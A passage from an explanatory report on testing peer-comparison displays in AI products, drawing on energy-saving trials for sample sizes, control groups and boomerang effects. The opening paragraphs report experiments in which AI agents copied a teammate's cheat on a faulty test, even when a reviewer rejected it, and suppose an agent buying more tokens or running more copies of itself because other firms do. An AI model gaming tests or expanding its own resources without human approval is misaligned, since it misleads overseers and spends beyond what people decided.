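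Vaid then changed how the same cheat was labelled. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 percent of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated. Telling agents that the record only described what teammates had done barely helped. In terms of norms research, agents responded both to what others did and to signs of approval, and an explicit rule against the behaviour often did not stop them.

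The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also points out that a teammate's code shows an agent both that others cheat and how to do it, while a percentile in a peer display doesn't show how. His results are therefore a better guide to agents that share their work than to agents that read a benchmark.

But an agent that manages a company's software and has a budget might read that similar firms use twice as many tokens, then buy more or run more copies of itself. The provider would count those tokens in the next benchmark, which could prompt further purchases without any person deciding to use AI more. None of these experiments tested this. A company that delegates spending can easily reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve any purchase that the agent justifies by what other customers do.

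### Trials of peer displays in AI products

No published randomised trial appears to have isolated the effect of showing peer comparisons in an AI product, so the predictions above are based on evidence from related settings.

Almog's experiment included a public comparison of workers' AI use. After the image task, workers chose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile should emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Some learned that the feedback would also state whether their AI use was above or below average. These workers were more than twice as likely as the others to choose confidence, so the public comparison made people worry about seeming to depend on the AI. It could not affect how much they used the AI, because they had already finished the task.

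Several registered trials test other ways of encouraging AI use. The registration for the bank trial describes emails and training but no peer figure, and the trial has no results yet. Giuntella et al. (2026), in *Making Workers AI Ready*, planned to tell some of about 3,000 American workers that using or avoiding AI in a task would not affect their pay. This message is meant to remove the fear of being judged, which makes it nearly the opposite of a leaderboard. They also planned to measure whether people used AI and the quality and speed of their work.

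Ahmad, Fourney and Horvitz (2024), in *Measuring AI Adoption Across Randomized Nudges*, registered the trial design that would be easiest to adapt to test a peer display. They planned to divide about a million business users of an email program into seven groups. Six groups would each see a different sentence inviting them to try an AI writing coach, and the seventh would see no prompt. The sentences varied in whether they mentioned AI and in how much the coach offered to do. None mentioned other users, but a test of a peer display could add an eighth group that sees how many of their colleagues have tried the coach.

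## Testing a peer display before and after release

A company can test a peer display more cheaply than a utility can test a letter, because it can switch the display on for a random share of users and see in its own records what they do next. The main difficulties are deciding which groups to compare and finding enough people to detect a change of 1 or 2 percent.

### Which groups to compare

If a company compares the finished display only with no display, it won't know which part worked, the same problem Allcott had with the energy reports in Minnesota. Randomly assigning users to four groups solves most of this. The "no message" group sees nothing new. Users in the "own figure" group see only their own number, such as "You checked 3 answers in 10 this month". Those in the "peer figure" group see their own number beside the one for similar users, and those in the "approval" group also get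 a word of praise if they are already doing well.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Own figure against no message | The effect of being counted and reminded |
| Peer figure against own figure | The effect of learning what others do |
| Approval against peer figure | The effect of praise |
| Approval against no message | The effect of releasing the finished display |

Testers can easily credit the peer figure with a change that people's own figures would have produced anyway. Goette and Lim (2026), in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, studied about 2,200 residents of four university residences in Singapore. Some bathrooms had shower heads with a light that went from green to red as the person used more water, some had a poster ranking their average water use against that of other bathrooms, and some had both. Others had a poster ranking their residents'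 air-conditioning use, with or without the lights. A control group had only a general poster about saving.

In bathrooms without the lights, the ranking cut water use by about 2 litres per shower, from a baseline of about 35. In bathrooms that already had the lights, it saved only about 0.3 litres more. A company that tested the ranking only against no message would not have learned how little it adds to the lights. The lights gave feedback during the shower, so they probably had a larger effect than a monthly figure in an app would.

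Chapter 17 of an evaluation manual for the US Department of Energy (Stewart and Todd, 2020) gives some rules for running such a trial. Someone independent should do the random assignment and check that the groups behaved alike beforehand. The control group should hear as little as possible about the study, since people who know they are being watched may change their behaviour. People who switch the display off must stay in the analysis, because nobody can tell which members of the control group would have done the same.

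### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest test is to release the display to everyone and compare this month with last month. Regression to the mean makes this comparison unreliable for heavy and light users, and outside events make it unreliable for the average. In the Singapore residences, a day that was one degree hotter added 13 minutes of air conditioning per resident, about 6 percent of normal use. A poster put up just before a slightly cooler fortnight would have looked several times more effective than a home energy report.

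A new model, an exam season or a change in usage limits could easily alter use of an AI product by more than 1 percent in a week. A randomly chosen control group goes through the same events, so comparing it with the group that sees the peer display helps isolate the display's effect.

### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

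n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, and d is the smallest difference the trial has to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

The San Marcos households that Schultz and colleagues studied used 15.03 kilowatt-hours a day on average, with a standard deviation of 7.10. A 2 percent saving would be 0.30 kilowatt-hours, so:

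n = 2 × 7.84 × 50.41 ÷ 0.0904 = about 8,700 homes per group

A reading from before the trial greatly reduces the number of homes needed, because it accounts for most of the difference between a large family and a single person. If r is the correlation between the earlier and later readings, the trial needs only (1 − r²) times as many homes. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19 percent of 8,700, or about 1,700. With 0.83, roughly the value in San Marcos, it is about 2,700.

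Halving the effect quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it. The last column of this table is for an AI product in which the standard deviation of use equals the mean, which is roughly true of the five users who send between 2 and 30 messages a day. That column also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between one period's use and the next.

| Effect to detect | Homes per group, no earlier reading | Homes per group, earlier reading (r = 0.9) | AI users per group, earlier reading (r = 0.5) |
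|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,700 | 1,700 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 35,000 | 6,600 | 118,000 |
| 0.5% | 140,000 | 27,000 | 470,000 |

The bottom row matters because the peer figure is only part of the display. If the whole display changes use by 1 percent and the peer figure accounts for half of that, the trial has to detect a difference of 0.5 percent between the "own figure" and "peer figure" groups. A large chatbot company could run a trial that large, but an employer with 3,000 staff could not.

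Stewart and Todd describe a way for a company with good records to check the numbers without the formula. The analyst takes two past periods and treats the later one as the trial. They split the users at random, add an invented effect to one group's figures and run the planned analysis. After a few hundred repeats, the share of runs that detect the effect is a fair estimate of the chance that the real trial would. The method also handles a few extremely heavy users better than the formula does.

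### What a small trial can tell you

By the same formula, a trial with 70 homes in each group and no earlier readings can reliably detect only differences of about 22 percent or more. Even with an earlier reading that correlates at 0.9 with the later one, the limit is about 10 percent. The four groups in San Marcos had between 63 and 81 homes each. The researchers could detect smaller changes by comparing each group with its own baseline, but regression to the mean distorts that comparison.

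Small trials can miss real effects, but a worse problem is that their statistically significant results can be greatly exaggerated or in the wrong direction. Suppose the true saving is 2 percent and many teams each run a trial with 70 homes per group. About 6 percent of the trials will find a significant difference, compared with 5 percent if the message did nothing. These significant results will all be changes of about 16 percent or more, at least eight times the true saving, and about a quarter will be in the wrong direction. If journals mostly publish the significant results, readers will see large, contradictory effects.

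A small pilot is still useful for finding out whether the display loads, whether people understand it and whether anyone is upset by it.

### When to assign teams instead of people

Assigning individuals at random works less well in an office, because employees affect one another. An employee who sees a percentile may mention it at lunch, and colleagues in the control group may then start watching their own use. If the display counts the whole team, treated employees can also change the number that others see. These effects usually make the display look weaker than it is, though they could make it look stronger if some people react against their colleagues.

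Goette and Lim assigned 257 whole bathrooms because everyone who used a bathroom would see its poster. They also checked whether people were avoiding the displays by showering elsewhere. This would have been easier on single-gender floors, where another suitable bathroom was nearby, but the results there were no different.

Assigning teams rather than individuals makes a trial less precise, because people in a team tend to behave alike and each extra member adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people. The larger sample is usually worthwhile for a workplace display, and if managers can see the display, it may make sense to assign whole departments. Assigning individuals is fine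 when the figure is private and the users don't know each other.

### Measuring the outcome, and for whom

If a trial measures only the displayed number, padding that number will count as success. If the display shows how often people check an assistant's answers, the main outcome should be something like the number of errors that reach finished work. Checking is worth recording too, because if people check more and the errors stay the same, they may be clicking a button without reading.

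The company should choose one main outcome before anyone sees the results. If it tests twenty, one will probably look significant by chance. Bonan (2026) followed this rule in *Beyond Single-Resource Nudges*, a registered trial with 190,638 customers of an Italian utility. In a plan of the same name, Bonan, d'Adda and colleagues chose combined use of water, gas and electricity as the main outcome. They list six further tests, held to a stricter standard because there are six, and treat everything else as exploratory. They wrote the plan after the reports had gone out but before the utility shared any results with them.

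An average effect near zero can hide a boomerang effect, so the analysis should also report effects separately for people who were above and below the peer figure before the trial. Control users never see a figure, so the analyst has to calculate the one they would have seen, as Bonan and colleagues plan to do for every control customer.

Goette and Lim did something similar, using the ranks of control bathrooms to remove regression to the mean. The ranking cut water use by about 3.9 litres per shower in bathrooms near the bottom and raised it by about 1.2 litres in those near the top. This is better evidence of a boomerang effect than San Marcos provides. But both estimates come from a straight line fitted through all the ranks, and Goette and Lim tested the line's slope, so the increase at the top is less certain than the overall pattern. The posters showed the best quarter of bathrooms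 in green, but this sign of approval was apparently too weak to prevent the increase.

A trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between light and heavy users as it needs to detect an average effect of the same size. A company that can't recruit that many should say that its subgroup results are uncertain.

### Effects on other behaviours

A peer display can change behaviour it doesn't mention. Someone who has just done well on one measure may feel entitled to relax on another, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also have less attention left for anything else. But saving in one area could remind them to save elsewhere.

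*For better or for worse* (Tiefenbeck, Staake and colleagues, 2013) found the first pattern in 154 apartments. Residents who got weekly feedback on their water use cut it by 6.0 percent but used 5.6 percent more electricity than the control group. *Spillovers from Behavioral Interventions* (Jessoe, Lade and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite, a small fall in summer electricity use among households that got messages comparing their water use with others'. The Tiefenbeck trial is small by the arithmetic above, although its repeated readings made it more precise than one reading per home would have.

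Goette and Lim found that neither the shower lights nor the shower ranking changed air-conditioning use, and that the air-conditioning ranking changed neither air conditioning nor showers. They call the results precise nulls because they could rule out a change of 12 minutes of cooling a day. But 12 minutes is 5.6 percent of normal use, so they would have missed a side effect as large as the main effect of a home energy report.

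In the same trial, residents paid for air conditioning by the minute while their rent covered water, and the ranking reduced only their water use. This is evidence against the idea that comparisons work mainly by prompting people to save money, although residents who watched a prepaid balance may have had little air-conditioning waste left to cut.

The Italian trial will be large enough to detect much smaller effects, about 0.6 percent of average use if homes there vary as much as those in San Marcos. It tests whether adding a combined score for water, gas and electricity improves on separate reports. All the customers already get comparisons for at least two of the three, so the trial can't show whether giving a comparison for one utility to people who had none would affect their use of the others. It also records whether people cancel their gas or electricity contracts, and a company with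 a subscription product should track cancellations too.

A peer display in an AI assistant could also affect other behaviour, most obviously the work people do without the assistant and the questions they ask colleagues. If a display encourages people to check more answers, it is worth knowing whether they check less carefully. Stewart and Todd raise the related problem of double counting. If the display leads people to sign up for a training course, the teams running the display and the course may both claim the same improvement. Comparing sign-ups in the treated and control groups shows how many the display caused.

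### Why asking users is not enough

Product teams often ask people whether a feature influenced them, but the answers are a poor guide when the influence is a social norm. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians by phone about why they saved energy. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated protecting the environment 3.41 as a reason and the fact that others were doing it 2.93, the lowest of the four reasons offered. Yet their beliefs about how often others tried to save energy best predicted how often they said they tried themselves, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for beliefs about the environment. The survey alone can't show that norms caused the behaviour, because people who save energy may assume that others do too.

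The same researchers then ran the doorhanger test that Laskey described in his TED talk. They gave households one of five messages about saving energy and read their meters. Over the first month, households that read about their neighbours used about 8 percent less electricity than the other groups combined, after adjusting for earlier use. This group gave the lowest average score when interviewers asked how much the doorhangers had motivated them. By the second month, the difference in electricity use was no longer statistically significant.

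Only 46 homes with usable meter readings got the neighbour message, so the 8 percent saving is probably an overestimate. Even if the message had no true effect, the ratings would be a poor guide to which messages save energy, because people rated the environmental message highest and it produced no clear saving.

Users can still report what usage records can't show, such as whether a comparison embarrassed them or whether they would pay to stop seeing it. The company should ask the control group the same questions where they make sense, or it will not know how much of any annoyance comes from the display.

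### After release

Effects change as the novelty wears off and as the company changes its product, so a trial before release can't establish the display's lasting effect. The company should never show the display to a small random share of users. If nearly everyone else sees it, this held-out group needs only about half as many people as each group in an ordinary trial. Detecting a 1 percent effect would take a held-out group of about 59,000 users, under the assumptions in the last column of the table.

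Comparing the two groups every month or quarter also helps to catch gaming. If people who see the display send 5 percent more messages than the held-out group but finish no more work, some of the messages are probably padding. Other signs are usage clustered just above the cut-off for a better rating, or surges on the last day of the month. The analyst should check for these in the held-out group too, since some people work late on the last day of every month.

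After a year or so, the company can stop showing the display to a random part of the people who see it, as Allcott and Rogers did with the letters. It can then compare people who still see the display, people who used to, and people who never have. If those who used to see it behave like those who still do, they have probably formed a habit, and the company can show the display less often. If they go back to behaving like the held-out group, the display has been working as a reminder. Without a held-out group, the company would have to compare people before and after the change, which is less reliable. Stewart and Todd point out that the result applies only to people who have seen the display for about that long.

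Someone also has to check that the figure is accurate. The reference group changes as people join and leave, and an error in the count can grow when users respond to it and the company recalculates.

### Warning signs

- The displayed number improves and the outcome doesn't. People are probably padding the number, or it was a poor measure to begin with.
- Heavy users cut back and light users do more, and the same happens in the held-out group. This is regression to the mean, and the display deserves neither credit nor blame.
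- People who were doing well slip towards the figure while similar people in the held-out group don't. That is a boomerang effect.
- People who compare badly switch the display off or use the product less than similar people in the held-out group. They may be discouraged or resentful.
- A pilot finds an effect of 10 percent or more. The pilot was probably too small, or its users were unusually keen.
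- The effect is strong in the first fortnight and half as large two months later, which usually means that the display works as a reminder and nobody has formed a habit yet.
- The peer figure climbs every month while use in the held-out group stays flat. Users may be chasing a figure that their own responses push up, or the company may be counting something that no user did.
- The treated and control groups already differed before launch by more than chance would explain. Something went wrong with the random assignment, and it is better to start again than to adjust the results.
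- The average shows nothing, and the team reports a success among users aged 25 to 34 on mobile phones. Unless they named that group in advance, they probably searched until they found one.
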